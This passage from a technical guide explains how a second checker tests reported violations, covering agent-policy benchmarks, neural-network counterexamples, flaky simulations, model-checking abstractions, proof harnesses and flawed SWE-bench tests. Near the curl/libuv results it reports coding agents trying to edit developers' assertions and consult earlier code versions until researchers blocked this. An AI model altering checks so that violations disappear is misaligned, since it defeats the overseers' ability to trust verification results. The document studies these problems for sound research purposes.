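Human review also showed that a risky situation does not always lead to a violation. The benchmark has 120 cases, half designed to tempt an agent into a violation and half to be safe. Five language models completed every case, producing 600 records. People reviewed every record and changed 32 labels, or 5.3%. Of these, 14 were for risky cases in which the model had not carried out the forbidden action, for instance because it declined. The other 18 were for supposedly safe cases in which the model had broken a rule in a way the designers had not foreseen.

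The original labels recorded what the designers expected, so they did not show what a particular model did. A violation report based on the type of task or the agent's reputation has the same problem. The reviewers were a small group applying an invented company's rules, so the 5.3% is not an estimate for other settings.

### When the rule is ambiguous

More evidence doesn't help if people disagree about what the rule means. In one of the seven ambiguous cases Hua and colleagues found, a customer moved five flight reservations from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The verifier expected the agent to charge for the extra bags. The policy did not cover bags already on a reservation, and the labellers saw no violation.

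Three other cases involved a rule that an agent must stop and change its strategy after more than three identical requests. One agent listed the same files four times although nothing had changed in between. This broke the rule as written, but the rule was meant for agents stuck in a loop, and the labellers did not count it as a violation.

Those labellers were three language models, and their majority verdict served as the reference. Two people also reviewed a sample of 30 runs from the benchmark with the repeated requests and, after discussing their differences, agreed on five violations. The models had found only one of them. One of those five, a run in which an agent kept rereading a document around a single edit, is among the 22 supposed false alarms, so the figure of 22 depends partly on whose reading of the rules is correct.

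Some cases in this group are not ambiguous. In one, a rule required verification before a destructive action, and an agent checked the member counts and recent messages of two chat channels before archiving them. The verifier accepted only one specific information request as verification. If the rule did not require that request, the verifier's version of the rule was wrong.

The second checker should begin by writing down each plausible reading of the rule and the verdict that would follow from it. If the verdicts are all the same, the ambiguity doesn't affect this report. If they differ, the report stays undecided until the rule's owner chooses a reading. The owner would be the airline for the bags and the employer for the reference sheet. A majority view among labellers can show how readers understand the text, but only the airline can decide what it charges for.

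The owner may have an interest in the outcome. In the insurance scheme, the company that writes the promise also pays when its agent breaks it, so it would benefit from a narrow reading. Hua and colleagues therefore lock the program that checks the rule before the agent starts work. The company can't change the rule after a claim, but any mistake in the program is locked in too. The scheme also has no "undecided" verdict. If the company fails to supply the log, the user is entitled to the payment, so a payment does not prove a violation, as Hua and colleagues note.

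The owner should state whether the answer explains the existing rule or changes it. An explanation settles the open report and any others that involve the same question. A change applies only to what agents do afterwards, so the checker still needs to know what the old text meant. The checker should keep the answer and its date with the rule, so that the next report of the same kind can be checked without waiting for the owner.

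## Reproducing the reported violation

Once a checker knows that the rule covered the case, the most direct way to test the report is to run the system on the reported input and see whether the output breaks the requirement.

To reproduce a violation, the checker sets up the version of the system named in the report, restores its recorded state and confirms that the requirement applies to the reported input. The checker then runs the system on that input and checks whether the output meets the requirement.

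The test should use the output from rerunning the network and ignore the one in the report. The rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* called for tools to supply both an input and the network's output for each violation they found. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from what the organisers got when they ran the network, so the organisers discarded all the supplied outputs and used only the inputs.

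The checker can run either the system in use or a fixed reference copy. The system in use shows what its users would get, but replaying the case on it can repeat the harm. If an agent made an unauthorised payment, for example, a replay with the live banking tool could send the money again. A reference copy avoids this and lets several checkers get the same result. But it may differ from the system in use in version, data or the machine it runs on.

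A successful replay shows that the tested system violates the requirement, as the test encodes it, on this input. This conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the verifier. But the input may never occur in real use, and the test may be wrong, for instance because it compares the output with an incorrect image label. If the replay used a reference copy of the system, someone also has to confirm that the system in use behaves the same way.

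### Counterexamples for neural networks

Replaying a counterexample for an image classifier takes a single run of the network. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines a requirement by a precondition φ, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition ψ, which describes the outputs it allows. A verifier has to establish that, for every input x that satisfies φ, the network's output N(x) satisfies ψ. A counterexample is a single input x that satisfies φ but whose output N(x) does not satisfy ψ.

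A common requirement is robustness, which means that small changes to an image must not change its classification. Let x be the original image, t its class and ε the largest change allowed in any one pixel. The network gives each class i a score and picks the class with the highest one. The requirement is then:

for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ᵢ for every class i other than t.

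Suppose x shows a handwritten 7, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01. A counterexample would be an image that the network classifies as a 1 even though no pixel differs from x by more than 0.01. The checker compares the two images pixel by pixel, then runs the network once on the new image and looks at the scores.

Running the network a few times can't establish the opposite claim, that no such image exists. The competition's rules came to reflect this difference. According to Brix and colleagues, the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote in 2021. Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has been counted as wrong unless it supplies a valid counterexample. This matters most when one tool finds a counterexample that all the others miss. A vote would penalise the only tool that was right, whereas a single run of the network can confirm the counterexample.

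### Why borderline cases disagree

Running the network settles most disputes, but different computers can get slightly different outputs from the same network and input. This happens because floating-point arithmetic rounds results to a limited number of digits, an effect that Szász and colleagues studied.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five implementations of the same kind of network layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. They ran the first layer of a network on a standard test set of handwritten digit images, and the implementations generally showed different rounding errors.

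They also changed one pixel of an image by at most a millionth, and the network's scores moved up and down irregularly. A small change to the input can change the scores sharply if it switches one of the network's units on or off, but every unit stayed in the same state, so the movement came from accumulated rounding errors.

Errors of this size don't matter if the network scores the image 4.2 for a 7 and 3.1 for a 1. But if the two scores differ only in the sixth decimal place, one implementation may classify the image as a 7 and another as a 1.

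Jia and Rinard looked for such images on purpose. They darkened an ordinary image until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified the network as robust around it. They then used the verifier to find an allowed variation that the network came very close to misclassifying. They added tiny random changes to this variation until the implementation did misclassify it, even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such misclassification.

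Their attack exposes violations that a verifier misses, but it also matters for reported violations. Each implementation has its own images of this kind, so a counterexample that works on a graphics processor may fail on an ordinary processor. The violation is still genuine if the product uses the graphics processor. A checker who can't reproduce a borderline counterexample should therefore try the implementation that the product uses before drawing a conclusion.

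Checking whether the input was allowed is much less sensitive to rounding. It takes one subtraction per pixel and a search for the largest difference, so rounding errors cannot accumulate. Jia and Rinard note that these operations are precisely defined on any machine that follows the usual floating-point standard. A validator can therefore check the input strictly even if it has to allow some tolerance on the output.

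### How VNN-COMP 2026 validates counterexamples

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance on the specification's constraints, including those on the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that the organisers changed this because a tolerance on the input alters the problem the tools have to solve.

Let f(x) = x for inputs from 0 to 1, and require f(x) to be at most 1. This requirement holds. Suppose a tool submits the input 1.00005. The output is also 1.00005, which is above 1, but the input is outside the permitted range. A validator that accepted inputs up to 1.0001 would count this as a violation. One tool could then prove the requirement while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the relaxed rules.

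In 2026 the input must satisfy the original specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed environment using ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, which executes neural networks stored in a standard format. If the output meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is CORRECT. If it misses them by at most 0.0001, the counterexample is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE.

Both classes earn full points, but only a CORRECT counterexample can refute another tool's proof. The table applies the rules to f and to a second system, g(x) = 1.2x, with the same input range and requirement. A violation needs an output above 1.

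| System | Submitted input | Recomputed output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1.00005 | 1.00005 | Incorrect, because the input is out of range |
| f(x) = x | 0.9 | 0.9 | Incorrect, because the output is 0.1 too low |
| f(x) = x | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, because the output is only 0.00005 too low |
| g(x) = 1.2x | 0.9 | 1.08 | CORRECT |

In the third row, f never breaks the requirement, yet the tool gets full points for reporting that it does. This is because the same class can also contain genuine violations. For example, a network's exact output might be 1.00003, while rounding in the reference environment gives 0.99998. The organisers can't distinguish the two cases by running the network, so they don't penalise either. A tool that proves the requirement for f also keeps its points, because the near miss doesn't count against it. Outside a competition, a result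 in this class should leave the report undecided.

The tolerance is also absolute, so its effect depends on the size of the network's outputs. A deviation of 0.0001 is negligible if the outputs are in the hundreds, but it is a tenth of the value if they are around 0.001. Anyone who applies the rule to another system should choose a tolerance that suits that system's outputs.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct result, whether it proves a requirement or finds a violation, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It scores 0 if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". If p is the probability that a result is correct, reporting it earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. A tool can usually reach this level of confidence in a violation by running the network on the counterexample before submitting it.

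The published results count the violations each tool found, but do not separate the two classes of counterexample. The numbers for five tools in the main track are:

| Tool | Violations found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 695 | 58 |

A single benchmark of text classifiers accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58, which suggests a specific fault more than general unreliability.

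An early prototype called Agate received 955 penalties and no credit for any violation. In an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, nearly all of its 46 penalties were for problems where other tools had found a valid counterexample. Agate may have reported these violations correctly without usable evidence, or wrongly declared that the requirement held. Both mistakes are counted in one column of the results. The distinction hardly matters in a competition, but a second checker has to make it, because a report without evidence can still be true.

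The organisers concede that a fixed environment does not remove the numerical problem. The reference output is itself rounded, and a counterexample very close to the limit could change class if someone ran the network differently. Fixing the software and the tolerance makes the answer reproducible within the competition, but the answer still depends on the implementation. The organisers ran the reference on the processor of whichever machine type the tool's team had chosen, so the processor could differ between tools even within the competition.

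For a system in use, the best reference is usually the software and hardware it runs on. The checker should also record how much the output violated the requirement. If this margin is much larger than the differences between implementations, other people can probably reproduce the violation on their own machines.

### Systems that vary from run to run

A classifier in a fixed environment will normally give nearly identical scores each time, but a robot or simulated car may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Engineers call such a test flaky.

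Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied two systems whose test results vary between runs for different reasons. One is an industrial program that assigns an elevator to each call. Its simulator is deterministic, but the program searches for good assignments with a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices. The other is a small mobile robot in the Gazebo simulator. Most of its variation comes from outside the control program, such as from the physics calculations, the processing of camera images and delays in messages between software components.

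Flaky results are common in simulated driving. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz et al., 2025) examined scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A third of the scenarios were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The flakiness came from unintended causes in the simulator, such as bugs and the rendering engine.

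Other estimates vary widely. According to Valle and colleagues, Amini and colleagues found that between 4% and 68% of driving tests were unstable by one measure, depending on the configuration, and up to 74% by another. They also found that rerunning the tests could change the number of failures detected. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports instability in only 1% to 5% of tests, depending on what counted as a failure.

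The definition of failure matters because many driving requirements set a limit, such as a minimum distance to other cars. If a car stays about 2 metres away and the limit is 2 metres, small variations between runs can change the verdict. With a limit of 1 metre, the same runs would all pass.

The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a dataset, but a second checker can't discard flaky violations. A car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten has a serious fault, and the other nine runs don't make the report a false alarm.

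### How often to repeat a replay

The number of runs needed depends on how often the failure occurs. Suppose it occurs with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing one, this probability must be at most 5%, so the checker needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs.

Running a simulation this often can take a long time. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), a set of driving scenarios in CARLA took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours. At 13 minutes a run, the cost would be:

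| Failures per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | About 1 hour |
| 20% | 14 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 13 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 65 hours |

If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, a single replay will miss it 90% of the time, so one clean replay is very weak evidence against the report. More clean runs lower the upper limit on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. After n clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3/n, so a hundred clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

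The checker can stop at the first reproduced failure if the requirement is that something must never happen. If the requirement limits how often it may happen, say to one run in a thousand, a single failure doesn't show a violation, so the checker has to estimate the rate.

A report is more useful if it gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Suppose a report records eight failures in ten runs, and the checker then sees none in ten. If the true failure rate were 80%, the probability of seeing none would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Chance is not a plausible explanation, so the checker should look for a difference between the two set-ups, such as another software version or starting state. Ten runs without a failure still don't show that the original failures were false.

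Replay is useful for estimating how often an agent makes a mistake, but some reports are about a single past action. For example, a verifier may report that an agent deleted a customer's file on Tuesday. If the log is authentic and complete, it proves the deletion, even if the agent asks for permission in each of the next twenty runs.

A failed replay shows that the report's counterexample is wrong if the system is deterministic and the checker has reproduced the version, state and input exactly. The system may still contain a violation, as it may when a witness is refuted.

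### Fixing the seed and the state

The checker can often make a replay more reliable by removing sources of variation. Programs usually derive their random choices from a starting number called a seed. If the simulator is deterministic, as in the elevator program, reusing the original seed should reproduce the same choices and so the same run.

However, repeating that run with the same seed adds no information, because ten identical runs amount to one observation and the formula above assumes independent runs. The checker should use the original seed to confirm that the failure occurred and then other seeds to find out how common it is.

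A random seed would control only part of the variation in the robot test, because it doesn't determine how long the processor spends on an image or when a message arrives. Running the test on a machine that is doing nothing else may reduce these timing differences, but probably won't eliminate them.

The starting state can be just as hard to restore. CARLA lets the user set how many other vehicles and pedestrians a scenario should contain, but *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* points out that it does not record how many it actually placed. Two runs with the same configuration can therefore have different traffic. To reproduce a collision, the checker needs the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians as well as the configuration file.

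With an AI agent, the checker can replace the live tools with their recorded replies, so the agent sees the same search results and account balance as before. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If it makes a different call, there is no recorded reply, and the checker has to stop or continue with a simulated tool.

Shortening the input also makes a replay more reliable, and delta debugging is a standard way to do it. It removes part of an input that causes a failure, runs the system on the rest, and keeps the shorter version if the failure still occurs. It repeats this until removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A test of the elevator program may cover a whole day and thousands of passengers, but the failure may depend only on the few calls just before it.

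The original method decides after one run whether a shorter input still causes the failure. With a flaky system, that run may pass by chance, and the method would then keep parts of the input that it could have removed. Valle and colleagues therefore repeat the runs, group the failures by kind and compare their statistics with those of the original failure. The comparison also guards against producing an input that triggers a different fault. Their faster versions try several reductions first and repeat runs only when necessary.

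They found that the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones. They attribute this to the removed parts, which had introduced random effects unrelated to the failure. A checker who fails to reproduce a long scenario could therefore try replaying only the part just before the failure, starting from the state recorded where that part begins.

### Failures caused by the simulator

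Even a failure that occurs in every run may come from the simulator and not from the driving software. For example, a simulator might place a pedestrian in front of a moving car, too close for any car to stop. The collision would be reproducible, but we could learn little from it about how the car would behave on a road.

One way to look for such cases is to replay the scenario in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the same driving test can give different results in different simulators, or when repeated in the same one. Its method, MultiSim, combines simulators to search for failures that do not depend on any one of them.

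If a second simulator reproduces the violation, a simulator fault is less likely, unless both simulators share a flaw, such as an unrealistic model of tyres on a wet road. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the first simulator may have produced a collision that could not happen in reality, or the second may leave out the glare or delayed braking that caused it. The checker then has to find where the two runs diverge and establish which simulator is closer to real conditions at that point.

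## Testing the verifier's assumptions about the environment

Simulators and verifiers that analyse a model of a system both rely on assumptions about the environment, and may report a failure that depends on a false one. For example, a simulator might unrealistically put a pedestrian directly in front of a moving car. The second checker has to find the false assumption and work out whether the failure could still happen without it.

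### Why simplified models produce impossible failures

A circuit with 500 one-bit memory cells can have 2⁵⁰⁰ (more than 10¹⁵⁰) states. Model checkers handle this many states by abstraction, which means sorting them into groups and treating each group as a single state.

In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000), the simplified model can move from one group of states to another if some state in the first has a transition to some state in the second. The model therefore over-approximates the original, meaning it allows every run of the original and possibly others, so if every run of the model meets a requirement, every run of the original does too.

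The model also allows behaviour that the system doesn't have, because it doesn't record which state within a group the system is in. This is why the two-state traffic light described earlier can stay on "go".

Simplifying a model can also remove behaviour, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) call under-approximation in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. Checking such a model can produce a false pass, but any violation found also exists in the original. A handwritten model of the environment may add some behaviour and omit other behaviour, in which case either a pass or a reported violation can be wrong.

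### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

Clarke and colleagues turned the check for spurious counterexamples into an automatic loop:

1. Build a simplified model by grouping states.
2. Check the requirement on this model. If it holds, stop, because it also holds in the original.
3. If it fails, take the counterexample and try to follow it in the original system.
4. If the original can follow it to the end, report a genuine violation.
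5. If not, find the group where the attempt broke down, split it, and go back to step 2.

In step 3, the algorithm starts with all the initial states in the counterexample's first group. It then computes which states in the second group the system can reach from them in one step, then which states in the third, and so on. If one of these sets is empty, the counterexample is spurious.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has 12 states in four groups: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The model checker reports a run that passes through the groups in this order. In the original program, the run can start in 1, 2 or 3 and continue to 4, 5 or 6. In the third group it can reach only state 9, which has no transition to the fourth group. The model allows the last step because state 7 has a transition to the fourth group, but the program never reaches state 7.

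The refinement therefore puts states 7 and 9 into different groups, which removes this counterexample. State 8 can go in either group. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, so the researchers use a faster method that may add more groups than necessary.

In theory, the loop always ends, because the program has finitely many states and no group can shrink below one state. It ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample, provided that violations of the requirement are paths or cycles of states.

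A second checker can use the same idea without the automatic tool. The step at which the original stops following the counterexample shows which distinction the model lacks. In the traffic light example, the model doesn't distinguish green from amber.

The researchers also applied the method to a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 memory cells, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. Their tool initially left out 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. However, Fujitsu's engineers had already reduced the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600. The tool checked its counterexamples against this reduced design, so it could not have detected a mistake in the manual reduction. A counterexample is always "realised" in some more detailed description, which may itself be wrong about the hardware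 or its surroundings.

### Verifying one function at a time

Large programs are often too complex to verify whole, so engineers verify single functions. They write a proof harness, a small program that stands in for the function's environment. It calls the function with symbolic inputs, which represent any possible value, and replaces the function's dependencies with simple models. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, compare this to unit testing, except that a harness covers all inputs its assumptions allow rather than particular ones.

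Assumptions about the environment are common and usually take only a few lines of code. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 verification set-ups from 24 open-source projects. The median harness had seven lines of code. Of the set-ups, 63% restricted the inputs, 31% replaced called functions with models and 54% limited how often loops could run. Any of these choices can affect the verdict.

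*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) gives the example of a function called `add`, which passes its input to another function, `toAdd`, and adds the result to a counter. An assertion in `add` requires the counter to rise by at least 0 and at most 10.

`toAdd` is supposed to return a number between 0 and 10. It makes negative inputs positive and then reduces anything above 10 to 10. But the 16-bit type "short" only holds numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so −32,768 can't be made positive and stays unchanged. A later line raises anything below −10 to −10, so `toAdd` returns −10. The counter then falls by 10 and the assertion fails.

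The harness for `add` replaces `toAdd` with a model of what it may return. A coding agent, a language model that can run tools, wrote four models in turn:

| What the model lets `toAdd` return | Counterexample from the verifier | What the real `toAdd` returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short | Input 0, return value −67 | 0 | Spurious |
| −10 to 10 | Input 0, return value −4 | 0 | Spurious |
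| 0 to 10, or −10 | Input 0, return value −10 | 0 | Spurious |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is −32,768 | Input −32,768, return value −10 | −10 | Genuine |

The fourth model is still loose. For example, it lets `toAdd` return 7 for the input 3. This doesn't matter, because the assertion accepts any increase from 0 to 10.

Suppose an engineer tries to stop the false alarms by specifying that `toAdd` returns a number from 0 to 10, as intended. This removes all three spurious counterexamples, but it also removes the genuine one, so the verifier reports that `add` meets its requirement. The model is now too restrictive because it describes what the programmer intended and leaves out the bug.

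### Two guards against a wrong model

Shanmuganathan and colleagues use a soundness guard to catch this mistake rather than relying on the agent to avoid it. The guard tests every model of a dependency against the real code. It runs the verifier on a small program that calls the real `toAdd` with an arbitrary input and asserts that the model allows the result. For the model "0 to 10", the verifier would find the input −32,768, and the guard would return it to the agent as proof that the model is wrong.

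The four models in the table all passed this guard. But in early experiments, some language models wrote models that excluded real behaviour, so the researchers consider the guard essential. The guard needs the dependency's code, so it can't be used on closed-source libraries, and it also needs a conclusive answer from the verifier.

When the verifier reports a counterexample for the whole harness, the precision guard replays the values the verifier chose with the real `toAdd`. If the same assertion fails, the agent reports a violation. If the program runs without a failure, the counterexample relied on behaviour that only the model allows, and the agent has to refine the model.

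If the verifier finds no violation, the guard checks that at least one execution can reach the end of the harness. If none can, the assumptions exclude every execution and the result is vacuous. For example, assuming that a number is both below 0 and above 10 would "prove" any requirement, because no execution is left that could violate it.

Vacuous proofs also occur in published software. Kolyakov and colleagues found one in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level programming of x86-64 processors. One proof covered inputs that should make the code stop with an error, and a second covered the rest. The condition for the error proof was that an address differed from A or differed from B. Since A and B are different, every address differs from at least one of them. The second proof therefore had no inputs to check, and it passed.

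The researchers found 11 harnesses in which a wrong condition excluded relevant inputs or made a check meaningless. There were probably more, because they looked for conditions that contradicted their own apparent purpose, and a clearly written assumption that real callers violate would not have stood out.

A second checker can test for a vacuous result by adding an always-false assertion to the end of the harness. If the verifier doesn't report that assertion as failing, no execution reached it. This test catches only assumptions that exclude every execution. The model "0 to 10" would pass, because it excludes only the input that matters and leaves thousands of others.

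### Results on curl and libuv

Shanmuganathan and colleagues tried the method on three old bugs, two in curl (a program for transferring data over networks) and one in libuv (a library for input and output). In curl, one assertion failed when a DNS response had extra bytes at the end, and another failed when an HTTP header had an empty name. In libuv, an assertion rejected the highest valid Unicode character, and the developers fixed the bug by correcting the assertion.

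The verifier, CBMC, found all three violations in the old versions using harnesses the agent built. It reported no violations in the corrected versions, but it proved the assertion only for libuv and returned "unknown" for both curl bugs. The precision guard prevented 11 false reports.

The study is too small to show how often the guards would help elsewhere. It covers three bugs and the `add` example, all with one language model. The researchers also chose bugs whose assertions were already in the code and told the agent which function to examine. In one run on a curl bug, the agent found the violation by reading the code and then ran it, while in another run on the same bug, CBMC found it.

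The agents also tried to change the developers' assertions and look up earlier versions of the code, so the researchers blocked both. An agent that can edit the assertions can make any violation report disappear without fixing the bug.

Three other verifiers found the libuv violation with the same harness, which makes a fault in CBMC unlikely but doesn't test the harness itself.

### Can the system reach the starting state?

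The precision guard's replay starts at the function under test. Shanmuganathan and colleagues state that it doesn't establish whether the whole program can reach the counterexample's initial state. For example, `add` does fail at −32,768, but if every caller passes a number between 0 and 100, that failure never occurs when the program runs. A new caller could still trigger it.

Callers often guarantee conditions that nobody has written down. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `read_u32`, a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that they are there. The paper's tool, BMC-Agent, first assumes only that the memory address is not null. The verifier then finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable at that address. But the packet parser that calls the function checks the length first, so this counterexample can't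 occur through the parser. BMC-Agent adds the assumption that four bytes are readable and verifies the function again.

BMC-Agent tests each counterexample in four stages:

1. It replaces the models of called functions with their real code, keeps the inputs from the counterexample and runs the verifier again.
2. It works upwards through the callers and asks at each step whether the caller can supply these values.
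3. A language model writes a program that starts at the top of this chain of callers, and the tool runs it to see whether the fault occurs.
4. A language model judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system, since the test program might, for example, have skipped some initialisation.

The second stage checks each step separately, so it may accept a chain whose steps are each possible but can't all happen in one execution. For instance, one caller might pass on the bad value only in debug mode, and the next only when debug mode is off. The third stage catches this because a single execution has to go through the entire chain. Even then, Sun and colleagues note that the test program may have called the system in an order the system doesn't permit.

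They ran the tool on VibeOS, an operating system written largely with the help of language models. The verifier produced 3,670 raw counterexamples for 600 functions. The tool merged these into 785 groups and reported 43 candidates. The researchers read the source code and confirmed 21 of the candidates as concrete bugs that the system could reach. Just over half of the candidates failed this final review, although they had already gone through the automatic checks. The researchers excluded candidates that needed further assumptions about the environment, so some of the excluded ones may be real bugs under other conditions.

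The search for callers also depends on what counts as part of the system. `read_u32` is a public function, so a program outside the project may call it with a buffer that is too short. If the function's documentation requires four readable bytes, that caller is at fault, and the reported violation in `read_u32` arises only because the verifier was missing that assumption. If the function is supposed to handle any buffer safely, the violation is genuine even though no existing caller triggers it. Someone responsible for the interface has to decide which was intended.

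### Adding a missing assumption

If a counterexample depends on an impossible state, the usual fix is to add an assumption that excludes it, but this can easily hide a genuine violation. Sun and colleagues point out that a counterexample's disappearance is uninformative by itself, because any counterexample disappears once an assumption excludes it. The verifier can't distinguish a condition that the callers already guarantee from one that excludes executions that can actually occur, because it doesn't analyse the callers.

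A warehouse robot must stop before it touches a person, and the verifier reports a collision with someone approaching at 20 metres per second. Nobody walks that fast, so the model needs a speed limit for people. But an engineer who keeps lowering the limit until the proof succeeds might end up at 1 metre per second. The proof would then not cover people walking at a normal pace, and the robot may run into them.

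A safer procedure has four steps.

**State the assumption.** It should be precise enough that someone could show it to be false, for example: "No person in the robot's area moves faster than 3 metres per second." Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both falsifiable and satisfiable, meaning that it can fail but can also hold. They left statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because no observation could contradict them. They also define what an assumption does:

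(the model has the guaranteed property) and (the assumption holds in operation) ⇒ the real system has the property.

If someone runs through the warehouse at 5 metres per second, the second condition is false. The proof then guarantees nothing about what the robot will do, though the robot may still stop in time.

The reason for the assumption should convince someone who has never seen the alarm. For the robot, the evidence could be speed measurements from the warehouse, including busy shifts, or a barrier that keeps out vehicles and people who are running. The engineer should use this evidence to choose the assumed maximum speed before checking whether the proof succeeds.

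A software verifier can partly test an assumption by checking that it holds at every known call. BMC-Agent does this before it accepts a new assumption, and its checks rejected 95 proposed restrictions in the VibeOS experiment. Ideally, Sun and colleagues would also require that any other counterexamples the assumption excludes have been shown to be spurious. The tool can't enforce this, because the verifier never lists every possible counterexample. A sound justification still protects the genuine ones, because an assumption that holds at every real call can't exclude a failure that a real call would cause.

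**Verifying again.** The new assumption may remove one counterexample and leave others. With a limit of 3 metres per second, the verifier might still find a collision with someone who steps out from behind a shelf at walking pace. The checker should also test for a vacuous result and verify that the callers satisfy the added condition.

Another useful test is to put a known bug back into the code, since a harness that misses it may be too restrictive. Amusuo and colleagues did this with 89 known memory errors in four operating systems for small devices. They had written their harnesses partly by studying reported violations and adding assumptions that made the functions behave correctly, which could have hidden real bugs. The harnesses still detected 66 of the errors. They detected another eight only after the researchers raised limits such as the number of times a loop could run. Such a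 limit is also an assumption, and if it is too low, the verifier never reaches the failing step.

Engineers should keep monitoring an assumption during operation, because it can become false after they measure it, such as when the warehouse hires more staff or allows electric scooters. The robot should record any person moving faster than the assumed limit and, if possible, slow down or stop. In software, the program can often enforce the condition directly. For example, `read_u32` could take the buffer's length as a second input and refuse to read if fewer than four bytes remain.

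The record of the assumption should name the violation report that led to it. If the robot later measures someone moving at 4 metres per second, whoever maintains the proof can reopen the report and check whether the robot would have stopped in time.

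## Finding errors in the requirement, test or label

Even if the rule applied, the failure is reproducible and the assumptions hold, the requirement, test or label may differ from what the system's owner wanted. Running the system again can't reveal this error, because the system will fail the same way each time. The second checker has to compare the requirement, test or label with the intended task.

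### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench is a set of programming problems for comparing language models. Each problem comes from an issue, a reported fault or request that the developers of an open-source Python project have since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the new behaviour is correct and whether functions that worked before still work. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can depend on choices that aren't stated in the issue.

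OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A solution that reads the hints correctly but uses a different function name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

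Tests can also check behaviour that the task doesn't describe. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. It missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this together with two other issues, and their tests cover all three. The task describes only the missing root, so models often fixed that but failed the tests for the other two issues.

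In both examples the error is in the verifier, because the test misstates the task. A second checker can find such errors by looking for a sentence in the task that requires the behaviour each failed assertion tests. But a faulty test doesn't show that the rejected solution was correct, so the solution still needs to be checked. In the Pylint example, the checker could change the new function's name to the one used in the tests and run them again.

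### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026 it reported an audit of the 138 problems in this set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

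The audit found material faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, as with `get_annotation`, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description left out. A further 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are likely to be much more common among those. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, although o3 consistently solved those, so their tests accept at least one solution each.

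A second checker shouldn't assume a disputed test is fair just because another model has passed it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it, so the model had probably learned about the parameter in training.

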